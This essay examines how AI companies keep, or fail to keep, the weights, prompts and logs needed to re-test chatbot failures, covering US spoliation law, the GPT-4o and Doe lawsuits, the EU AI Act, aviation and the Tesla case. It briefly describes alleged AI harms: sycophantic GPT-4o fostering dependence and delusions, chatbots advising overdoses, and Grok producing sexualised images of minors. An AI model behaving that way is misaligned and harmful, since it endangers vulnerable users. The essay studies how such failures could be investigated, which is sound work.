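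De-identified text can still reveal who wrote it. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each name with a number. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* of 10 December 2025 cites law professor Paul Ohm's well-known article on such failures. Conversations with a chatbot are often longer and more personal than searches, so de-identifying them well means removing more, which makes them less useful for re-testing. The GDPR still applies to de-identified text if someone could reasonably trace it to a person.

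#### Locking the original

Encryption avoids this conflict because it leaves the text intact. The company encrypts each conversation with its own key and divides the key so that no single party can read the log. In a simple version, the key is a number k. The company picks a random number a and calculates three shares, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number:

s₁ = k + a, s₂ = k + 2a, s₃ = k + 3a

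It keeps the first share, gives the second to an independent custodian and the third to a court or regulator, and destroys k and a. Nobody can learn anything about the key from one share alone, because a could be any number. Any two shares are enough to recover the key. For example, 2s₁ − s₂ = k. The custodian would release its share only after a credible report of a failure or a court order. To delete a conversation permanently, two of the three parties destroy their shares, which makes every copy unreadable, even those on forgotten backup disks.

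OpenAI's locked store for the 2025 chats gives weaker protection than a split key, since OpenAI's own staff can open it. But with a split key, nobody can search the encrypted conversations for similar failures without unlocking them, so any automatic grading has to happen before encryption. Encrypted logs also remain personal data under the GDPR, although strong safeguards should make a given retention period easier to justify.

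Copies held by users could work in a similar way. Ordinary exports are too incomplete, but the company could give each user the complete record in an encrypted file that only an independent custodian can open, and keep only a hash of that file. If the user later hands in the file, a matching hash would prove that nobody has altered it. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 50 million conversations a day come to less than 600 gigabytes a year. However, many users would lose their files, and someone who used a chatbot to defraud other people would have good reason to destroy theirs.

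#### Testing on the provider's premises

In the remaining method, the conversations stay with the provider. Investigators define the failure and choose the number of runs. The provider then runs the original context on the restored system and shares only the result, such as "3 failures in 200 runs". Of the methods in the table, this one matches the original most closely and exposes the least text to outsiders.

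Its weakness is that the provider controls the test. In the same lawsuit, the publishers had to inspect OpenAI's training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI's engineers later erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. Investigators can protect themselves by keeping their own record of every run and including some test conversations whose results they already know. They also need the authority to extend a visit if technical problems disrupt it.

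A company could combine several of these methods. It might keep full logs for six months under split keys, unlock a log only after a credible report, and run the re-tests on its own premises with outsiders present. After six months it would keep only the reported cases and a small encrypted sample. Hardly anyone would read a stranger's conversation under this arrangement, and the fifth premise is plausible for it, but not for a readable archive of every conversation with no end date, which would create most of the risk for little extra evidence. In Europe, even the split-key arrangement would need a legal basis for the health data in the logs. The parties holding the key would also have to destroy it when a user made a valid erasure request, so some failures could not be re-tested.

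## Legal duties to preserve evidence that already apply

Companies already have several legal duties to keep evidence. Some apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, such as the EU's requirement that companies keep certain logs for at least six months. Others begin with an event. For example, an American company must stop deleting anything that may be evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Courts and regulators can also order a company to keep particular records, as a judge ordered OpenAI to do in *The New York Times*'s copyright case.

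If a legal duty covers only the conversation logs or only the model, investigators may not be able to re-run the conversation in which the failure occurred.

### When an American company has to stop deleting

In the United States, the general duty to preserve evidence comes from common law, the rules judges have built case by case. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what federal courts can do when a party loses electronic evidence. Grimm (2015), then a federal judge, explains that the rule leaves the common-law duty in place and doesn't create a new one.

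The duty begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, foreseeability depends on how clearly the company knew that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would matter to it. One court required more than "an equivocal statement of discontent". A patient's thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer would therefore not trigger the duty, but a lawyer's letter about an overdose would. A message from the patient saying that the answer put them in hospital is a less clear case.

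Suppose a chatbot recommends an overdose on 10 February and the company that runs it deletes logs after 30 days. If the patient's lawyer writes on 1 March, the company has 11 days to suspend the deletion. If the lawyer writes on 1 April, the log has been gone for almost three weeks, and the company has probably done nothing wrong. The model's weights may well still exist in April, and the company would have to keep them once it receives the letter if they are relevant.

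The duty covers stored electronic information in any form, as long as the company can retrieve it. Weights, system prompts and settings are all files, so they should qualify. No court appears to have decided whether a company must keep a model's weights so that the other side can re-test the model. The closest comparison is with a physical product, such as a ladder that collapses and injures someone. The ladder is usually the most important exhibit, and a manufacturer that scrapped it after hearing from the injured person's lawyer would face serious legal consequences. A model is easier to preserve, because the company can keep a copy and go on updating the live version.

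Information that a company never stores is harder to obtain, but a court can sometimes order the company to store it. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-sharing site to start keeping data that had existed only briefly in its server's memory. A judge could in principle order an AI company to keep data covered by a customer's zero-data-retention arrangement, although OpenAI said that the 2025 order in the copyright case exempted API customers who had one.

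The duty also applies only to evidence a party holds or controls. If the patient sues a clinic whose chatbot runs on a rented model, the clinic must keep its own prompts and records, but it can't stop the provider from retiring the model. Logs can also be outside a party's control. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told them it does not have possession, custody or control of the logs from the enterprise version of ChatGPT. The patient's lawyer would be wise to write to the provider as well as the clinic, since the provider might then expect to be sued too.

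A company's own retention rules can also create a duty to preserve evidence. In one case described in *Judicature*, a company's failure to carry out a hold required by its internal rules was enough. A plaintiff might therefore argue that Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models has legal force in a lawsuit. The argument might fail, because an obligation that exists for another reason doesn't automatically become a duty to the person suing.

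### What a court can do about lost evidence

Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve spoliation. For electronic evidence, a federal court applying Rule 37(e) has to find that:

1. the party should have preserved the information because of an actual or expected lawsuit;
2. it lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it;
3. nobody can restore or replace the information through further discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other.

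If the loss has damaged the other side's case, the court may order only what is necessary to repair the damage. If, and only if, the party that lost the information intended to deprive its opponent of it, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

The milder measures can still hurt the party being sanctioned. One court barred a party from offering testimony about what people had seen in a missing section of videotape. Other courts let the jury hear that evidence had disappeared and decide what to make of it. Another court imposed a $3 million penalty after a senior executive deleted a massive amount of email in bad faith. The publishers in the copyright case have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs,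 a request that OpenAI calls an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex.

Each part of the rule raises a difficulty when the lost evidence is an AI system. The intent requirement will rarely be met, because it depends on why the evidence was destroyed. A company that overwrites a model with a better one destroys the old system deliberately, but for an ordinary business reason. Even gross negligence does not meet the requirement. In a case involving the tractor maker Deere, the court refused to find bad faith because the documents had been destroyed under a routine retention policy.

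Whether the company took reasonable steps depends partly on cost. Courts ask whether its effort was proportionate to the case, and they try not to judge with hindsight. One court excused a company that lost a computer's browsing history when it routinely replaced the machine. A company that deleted a model after receiving a lawyer's letter would find it harder to argue that it acted reasonably, since storing a trillion weights costs a few hundred dollars a year. It would have a better argument for not keeping the conversations of all its other users, where the main concern is privacy.

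The company may also argue that a later model can replace the lost one. The plaintiff could answer that a newer model may fail far less often than the one that caused the harm. Anthropic found this when it compared two newer models with Claude Mythos 5.

The plaintiff's biggest problem may be proving that losing the evidence harmed the case. Having to piece evidence together from several sources isn't enough. If the patient has a complete transcript of the overdose advice, the company can argue that the transcript proves what happened and that nothing important was lost. The patient would then need to explain why the failure rate matters, perhaps because the company has called the answer a freak event that no reasonable testing could have caught.

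Suppose the patient succeeds, and the court forbids the company to argue that the failure was rare. That sanction may resolve their dispute fairly without the missing evidence, but nobody learns how often the chatbot recommended an overdose, and other patients who received the same advice are no better informed.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The lawsuits over GPT-4o are the most obvious cases in which a court could decide what an AI company must keep. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), signed by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco as proceeding JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, and plaintiffs in two of the cases opposed it. The lawsuits share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind them.

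The order does not mention preserving evidence. It paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over and barred the parties from filing discovery motions during the pause. Their lawyers still had to try to settle existing discovery disputes among themselves. Ten days later, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The plaintiffs would probably have struggled to get a ruling on the model in that time. No later order in these cases about weights, model versions or logs appears to have been reported.

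OpenAI has a preservation duty even without an order. These are state cases, so Rule 37(e) doesn't govern them directly, but California's duty begins at a similar point. In a 2023 case about a school surveillance video that had been automatically erased, a California appeals court held that the duty starts once a lawsuit is probable, not merely possible. The earliest of the twelve cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, was filed in August 2025. From then on, OpenAI had clear reason to expect litigation over GPT-4o, so its duty very likely covers every version it still had then.

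OpenAI's duty to preserve the model before August 2025 is less clear. It withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April. If it deleted the weights in May or June, the plaintiffs would have to show that product lawsuits were already probable. They could point out that in October 2024 a family had sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over a death. OpenAI could reply that a lawsuit over a competitor's product is too remote to show that one against OpenAI was probable. Its position would be weaker if the copyright case already required it to keep the model. That case may have done so, because the publishers had asked in February 2024 for documents showing how far the models stored their articles. But any such duty would have been owed in a different lawsuit and for a different purpose.

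The copyright case over newspaper articles may also have preserved logs that are useful in other lawsuits. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep storing chats that users deleted between spring and September 2025. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for much of that period. The stored chats may include conversations that a plaintiff's relative deleted that summer.

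A useful order to preserve "GPT-4o" would list every set of weights that answered users under that name, with the dates and system prompts. ChatGPT used at least three configurations under the name within five days in April 2025. But when the first plaintiffs asked for their eight cases to be coordinated, they wrote that all of them involved the same product "and even version". If the parties treat GPT-4o as a single version, OpenAI could satisfy an order that names only "GPT-4o" by keeping one file.

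The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT's memory, which stored intimate details about its users, helped to make them dependent on it. Testing that claim requires a record of what ChatGPT had stored about each person on the day of each conversation, because the stored details could be quite different by the time the account was last used.

### Doe v. OpenAI

A case filed in April 2026 led to an order about logs within days. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI block the man's account, preserve his complete chat logs and account records, and hand them over. They also asked for OpenAI's internal messages about its August 2025 decision on the account, which OpenAI had banned after its safety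 system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and then restored.

Doe's lawyers argued that an order to preserve the logs would add no burden for OpenAI, because the lawsuit already obliged it to keep them. That is generally the rule, but it does not settle when the duty began. Doe sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse on 13 November 2025, naming the man as her stalker and describing the reports about her that he was producing with ChatGPT. OpenAI replied the next day that this was "extremely serious and troubling". Her lawyers contacted OpenAI on 8 April 2026, and she sued the next day.

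The date the duty began could determine what evidence survives. If the man deleted a conversation on 1 December, OpenAI would normally have erased it by the end of that month. A duty that began with the November notice would have required OpenAI to save it, while one that began in April would have come more than three months too late. OpenAI could argue for the later date because Doe's notice asked for a permanent ban and did not threaten a lawsuit. But the notice also named the account and described a continuing harm, so it was much more than an equivocal complaint.

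At a hearing on 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers copies of the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The article mentions no separate preservation order. Handing over copies protects the logs better than such an order would, because the evidence no longer depends on OpenAI alone. Locking the account also stops the user from deleting conversations in the app.

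Complete logs matter here because Doe's side had seen only the titles of some conversations. One was "Fetal suffocation calculation", which sounds like a plan for violence. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that the title more likely referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy, but presents this as a guess.

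An objection in the same post is that the court restricted the man's access to ChatGPT without hearing from him, in a case to which he was not a party, though OpenAI raised his free-speech rights at the hearing. His conversations went to his opponent's lawyers by the same route, so the objection has some force for privacy too. A court could address it by ordering the company to save the logs immediately and deciding who may read them after the user has had a chance to respond.

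Doe did not ask for weights, system prompts or model versions. Her complaint blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI had by then removed from ChatGPT. Her lawyers should be able to show what ChatGPT wrote to this man, but without the model they can't measure how often it would have encouraged him, or whether a different version would have challenged his beliefs. Her request was sensible for an emergency application meant to protect her. She will need the rest of the configuration later if she wants to prove a design defect.

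### California's and New York's laws on frontier AI

Two American states have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models, and both focus on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reports to the Office need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

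SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the law's only retention rule, and it does not cover the model involved in an incident, the system prompt or the logs. A developer could report an incident on day 15 and delete the model on day 16 without breaking this law, although it might breach its duty to preserve evidence for an expected lawsuit.

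Most failures that investigators would want to re-test also fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers events such as catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of model weights that leads to injury. For example, a chatbot recommending the wrong dose to one patient would not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to supporting re-testing. It would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure, for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to California's law. Even under the original bill, developers would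 have had to keep only the description of a test and its results, and could have deleted the model they had tested.

Older rules for particular industries can require more. American stockbrokers, for example, have to keep business communications for at least three years, which would probably include a chatbot's answers to their customers. No general federal law requires AI companies to keep conversations.

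### Logs and documents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed record-keeping rules, but they apply mainly to high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, or in regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other laws, in particular on data protection, provide otherwise.

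The Act does not define these logs precisely enough to guarantee a re-test. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 12 lists minimum contents, including the times of use and the input that led to a match. For other systems, it describes only what the logs are for, such as detecting risks and monitoring the system in use. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles name no fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or tasks it delegates. A company might therefore comply by logging that an agent called a tool at 10:42, without recording the text the tool returned.

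Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after putting the system on the market. The documentation must describe the system's version, its design, the software and hardware it needs, and the changes made to it over its lifetime. These details would help investigators rebuild a configuration if they had the parts. But the Act does not require the provider to keep the weights, so years after an accident, an authority could have a thorough description of the system but be unable to run it.

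### Incident investigations under Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to preserve the system itself. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. The provider must then investigate, but under Article 73(6) it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

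Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack low priority, and the caller dies. The provider's engineers want to find the cause by changing the system's settings one at a time. If they work on the only copy, they may destroy the configuration that failed, so they have to tell the authority first. They could avoid the problem by saving a snapshot and experimenting on a copy.

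Article 73(6) restricts only investigations that alter the system, and it is doubtful whether an ordinary scheduled update counts as one. Once the provider has informed the authorities, the article doesn't require it to wait for permission or save the old version. The restriction also begins after the incident report, and the provider could replace the system several times in the 10 or 15 days before that report is due.

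According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, including Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Chapter III also contains the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much Article 73 can require in the meantime.

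Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly the most capable models), including the companies behind the largest chatbots. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice details this duty, and its signatories agree to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the code treats reconstructing this information afterwards as unreliable. Still, the information a company gathers for a report may be only a summary and a few log excerpts, which isn't enough to re-test the failure.

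### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts manufacturers at a disadvantage when evidence is missing. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Models released before then fall under the 1985 rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

Normally an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

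A second presumption helps claimants who have received the evidence but can't make sense of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A court could well apply this to a chatbot whose answers vary from run to run, and a measured failure rate would then be useful to either side.

The directive sets no retention period. A company that deleted its logs under a lawful 30-day policy, before anyone complained, no longer has them at its disposal, and national courts will have to decide whether that counts as a failure to disclose. If they decide it doesn't, companies would gain by deleting early. But a company without the old system would find it hard to rebut a presumption of defect, since it couldn't show the failure was rare. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the company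 expects a re-test to help it.

The time limits for suing are much longer than the six months for which the AI Act requires logs to be kept. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The manufacturer remains liable for ten years after the product went on the market, or up to 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Suppose claims arrive an average of one year after the failure, with the same exponential pattern as the late reports considered earlier. Logs kept for six months would still exist for only about 39% of claims. For the other 61%, the company could have met the AI Act's minimum and have no log to disclose.

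### The order to keep Grok's records

Regulators can close some of these gaps by ordering an individual company to keep evidence. On 8 January 2026, after reports that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission ordered X, the social network on which Grok runs, to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and extended an earlier order about X's algorithms.

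This is the broadest of the orders described here. "Data relating to Grok" could reasonably include weights, system prompts, filters and the requests that produced the images, although the Commission's announcement named none of them. xAI announced its main restrictions on such images the week after the order. If X and xAI complied, the less restricted version should therefore still exist, but versions that xAI had replaced by 8 January may not.

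Such an order depends on a regulator noticing the problem and acting within days, which is much more likely with a worldwide scandal than with a chatbot that occasionally gets a dose wrong. This one is also temporary, so X may resume deleting records in January 2027 unless the Commission extends the order again or another duty requires X to keep them.

### Which duties cover which evidence

In the table, "no" means that the duty does not expressly require a company to keep that type of evidence.

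| Duty | Weights | System prompt and settings | Conversation logs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty when a lawsuit is foreseeable | Probably, if relevant | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if they still exist | Often begins after routine deletion |
| 2025 order in the copyright case | No | No | Yes | Ended for most new logs in September 2025 |
| JCCP 5431 coordination order | No | No | No | Leaves preservation to the general duty |
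| *Doe* order | No | No | One user's, by handing over copies | Nothing to re-run them on |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | Keeps only unredacted documents, for five years |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | No | Concentrates on reporting |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | No | No | Event logs, for at least six months | High-risk systems only, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Description only | Description only | No | Nobody can run a description |
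| AI Act, Article 73(6) | Limits investigations that alter them | Limits investigations that alter them | No | No duty to save a copy |
| Product Liability Directive | If the company still has them | If the company still has them | If the company still has them | No retention period |
| Commission's order on Grok | Probably | Probably | Probably | One product, until the end of 2026 |

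## Proposals to require preservation

No duty now in force requires a company to keep a chatbot's weights, the rest of its configuration and its conversations together before anyone complains. Researchers have proposed rules that would come closer to this, and aviation has had a preservation rule for decades. How well such a rule would work for AI depends on when the duty begins, what it covers and which company must carry it out.

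### From the robot black box to agent logs

In an early proposal from robotics, *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. This recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021) extends the idea to "all robots (and AIs)" and to near misses. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) then set out a draft standard, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, for a device or software module that securely records a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions.

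A recorder of this kind can log a language model's failure, but it doesn't preserve the model needed to re-test it. Engineers can usually still examine a robot after it injures someone, but a company may have replaced its chatbot by the time anyone reads the log.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses activity logs and agent identifiers. An identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows the recipient that an AI is involved and possibly which one. If the false tip to the Philadelphia police had carried one, the police could have traced it in July instead of learning about it in October. The logs could range from brief summaries to every input and output, with more detail for riskier work. Companies whose tools an agent uses could keep their own logs, and cloud companies could watch for large deployments by users who run their own copies of a model.

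Chan and colleagues also explain why some logs may have to outlast the agent. In their example, an agent screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and then analyses how the new hires perform. Bias in its decisions might become obvious only when somebody compared hiring across many companies. By then the employer might have switched to another agent that inherited the first one's memory, and investigators would need the logs of both. Chan and colleagues present these measures as options to study and don't call for their immediate adoption. They warn that governments or companies could conduct surveillance using records of what agents do for people.

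Ezell and colleagues come closer to proposing what re-testing requires. They recommend that companies keep complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation requires it. The period could be longer from the start when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from people's accounts or processes material about weapons. Companies would also keep a change log for each new model version, describing the training data, feedback and methods behind the update and any changes to the scaffolding. After a severe incident, investigators could get access to the same model version in the same runtime environment, either on the company's premises or through a special API. Providing that access requires the old weights and software, so the recommendation implies keeping them, but they don't specify for how long.

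Pustozerova and colleagues are more concerned with tampering. They recommend storing an agent's full context in a form that nobody can alter, because malicious instructions may be in it only briefly. A version number is enough for memory that the agent can only read, but the company needs a full copy of memory that the agent can also write to. They would also record how much freedom the agent had by design and how much it used, because in some incidents a person approved the harmful step. They leave open how much activity before and after an incident companies should keep, and which items should be compulsory.

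### Wreckage and flight recorders

The US aviation rule settles several questions that these proposals leave open. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident or a listed serious incident. The operator must preserve, as far as possible, the wreckage, the cargo and mail on board, and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance, including flight and voice recordings. This duty lasts until the NTSB takes custody of the evidence or releases it. The operator must also keep its internal memos about the accident until the NTSB allows otherwise.

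Much of this would suit AI. The triggers are concrete and include events in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. An airline therefore doesn't have to guess whether a lawsuit is foreseeable, whereas an American AI company does. An AI rule could list events such as an agent breaking into a system outside its task, or a safety filter failing in public use. The EU's Article 73 is narrower. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it applies only when harm occurs, so an attacker could take over an agent without triggering it.

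The comparison is weaker on timing, because an airline knows at once that an aircraft has crashed, but an AI company may not hear of a failure until the log has expired. Recordings can be lost even in aviation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event before anyone cut its power.

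When an AI system fails, the company can store an exact copy for investigators and repair the original. It can't leave the original running unchanged until they arrive, because the same system may be answering millions of other people. An airline doesn't have this problem after a crash, since it can leave the wreck untouched and keep flying its other aircraft. But investigators can run the copy of an AI system thousands of times, while they can't repeat a crash with the same aircraft.

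An airline's report to the NTSB must also include the aircraft's registration marks, which identify a single aircraft. An AI rule would have to create an equivalent identifier, because Ristea and Mavroudis found that the name of a hosted model doesn't identify a single configuration. The aviation rule can put the whole duty of preservation on the operator because the airline has the aircraft, but a company that runs a chatbot on another company's hosted model has no copy of the model to preserve.

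The clause about mail is similar to a duty to keep chatbot conversations, because it makes the airline hold letters belonging to people who had nothing to do with the crash. But it covers only one planeload of letters, and a duty to keep every user's conversations would be far more intrusive.

### The Tesla data that turned up

Crash data from cars is a closer comparison in some ways, because manufacturers update the software in cars already on the road and hold much of the evidence themselves. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, is a useful example of what can go wrong.

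On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The driver, who later said Autopilot was on, was looking for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car automatically sent Tesla a "snapshot" of collision data. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion.

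The plaintiffs began asking for this data in 2023. Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot, although the snapshot was on its servers all along. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its index for the codes of the car's Autopilot computer and the trip, and had found neither.

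The plaintiffs could show this because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected, and an expert witness explained that switching it on could start automatic processes, including software updates, that would put the snapshot at risk. In October 2024 the hacker instead searched a forensic copy and found the deleted data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

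A Tesla engineer's testimony suggested that somebody at the company had probably acted to delete the central copy. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure to produce the data was intentional, but ordered Tesla to repay the cost of retrieving it.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot and awarded $243 million against it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported the following February that Judge Bloom had refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court that month to throw out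 the judgment or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages.

Both sides argued from the recovered data, which didn't settle who was to blame. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph a car travels 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned the driver, while Tesla argued that a driver watching the road would have had plenty of time to react.

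One lesson for AI is that a stored file is of little use if the company can't find it. A rule should therefore include retrieval tests, in which an outsider picks a few past conversations that the company should still have and asks for the complete records. Examining a copy is also safer than switching on the original. Finally, the plaintiffs needed evidence from a second source, outside Tesla's control.

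Chatbot users rarely have such a source, because they have at most a transcript and no equivalent of a crashed car's computer. Car owners may be losing theirs too. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access to crash data and that the same recovery would not work today.

The snapshot also recorded only one collision. To measure how often the 2019 version of Autopilot would fail in that situation, investigators would have had to restore the software and run it many times on the recorded sensor data.

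### Designing a rule

Both precedents suggest combining a standing duty to record with a duty to keep the recordings after an incident. For AI, the standing duty could require a company to keep every deployed version of its weights, system prompts, filters and serving software, which usually contain little about individual users. Conversations are much more private, so the company would keep them for a limited period and hold only those relevant to an incident for longer.

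A generous trigger for these holds would still affect few people. Suppose a service handles 50 million conversations a day, and one in a million leads to a credible report of harm. That makes 50 reports a day. If the company responds to each by holding the reported conversation and 1,000 similar ones, it holds about

50 × 1,000 × 365 ≈ 18 million conversations a year

or 0.1% of the total. A narrower trigger, such as a death or a lawyer's letter, would protect slightly more privacy but miss most of the failures that investigators could learn from.

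The rule also has to define the system in a way that survives constant updates. The change logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend could be the basis for this:

1. The company stores each version of each component once.
2. Whenever a component changes, the company writes a new list of all the versions in use and calculates a hash of the list.
3. Every conversation log includes the hash of the list that applied to each answer.

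An investigator could then look up the hash and rebuild the configuration, even if the company was testing several versions on different users that day. The company would store a few hundred components rather than a full copy of the system for every update.

The configuration should be kept for at least as long as people can sue, which under the EU's new product liability rules is generally ten years after the product goes on the market. Six months is more reasonable for ordinary conversations. Holds also need to end. In aviation, the NTSB decides when to release the evidence, and an AI regulator could do the same. Each hold should have a fixed review date so that people's conversations don't stay in storage through neglect.

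The best custodian depends on the type of evidence. Sending weights to a regulator would give thieves a second target, so the company should normally keep them and deposit only the hashes elsewhere. The Tesla case is a good reason to keep an encrypted copy of held conversations outside the company.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records an investigator can see and how much detail those records contain. Re-testing a failure requires one full conversation, while estimating how common it is may require only totals. Investigators will therefore rarely need to read many identifiable conversations, and a rule could require special permission to do so.

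Finally, the penalty has to make losing evidence more expensive than keeping it. Suppose a company faces a claim for $100 million, and the preserved system would raise its chance of losing from 20% to 50%. Without the system, the company saves on average

(0.5 − 0.2) × $100 million = $30 million

If courts detect and punish the loss half the time, the penalty has to exceed $60 million to remove the incentive. Making the company pay the other side's costs, as Bloom did in a case without proven intent, would be far less than that.

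A more practical penalty is a presumption that the failure was common, which the company could rebut with other evidence. This penalty would automatically be heavier in bigger cases. Unlike the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e), it need not depend on proof of intent, because the company would have known in advance what it had to keep. This would sometimes be hard on a company that lost a file by accident, so the law could allow a lighter penalty if it had passed its retrieval tests.

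### A retailer's customer-service bot

Many AI products involve at least two companies, and a rule that puts the whole duty to preserve records on one of them would usually leave a gap. Suppose a retailer of electric heaters runs a customer-service bot on a model it rents through an API. On 3 March a customer asks whether it is safe to plug a heater into an extension lead. The bot looks up the manual, which forbids this, but tells the customer it is safe. On 20 May the heater starts a fire. If the model provider deletes API logs after 30 days, it deleted its copy of the conversation on 2 April.

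| Evidence | Retailer (deployer) | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's system prompt | Yes | Only until its API log expires |
| Customer's messages | Yes, if it logs them | Only until its API log expires |
| Text of the manual as the model received it | Yes, if it saves each request | Only until its API log expires |
| Customer's order history | Yes | Only what the retailer sent to the model |
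| Weights | No | Yes |
| Serving software and routing | No | Yes, if it keeps old versions |
| Provider's safety filters | No | Yes, if it keeps old versions |
| Full reasoning trace | Often not | Possibly, until its API log expires |
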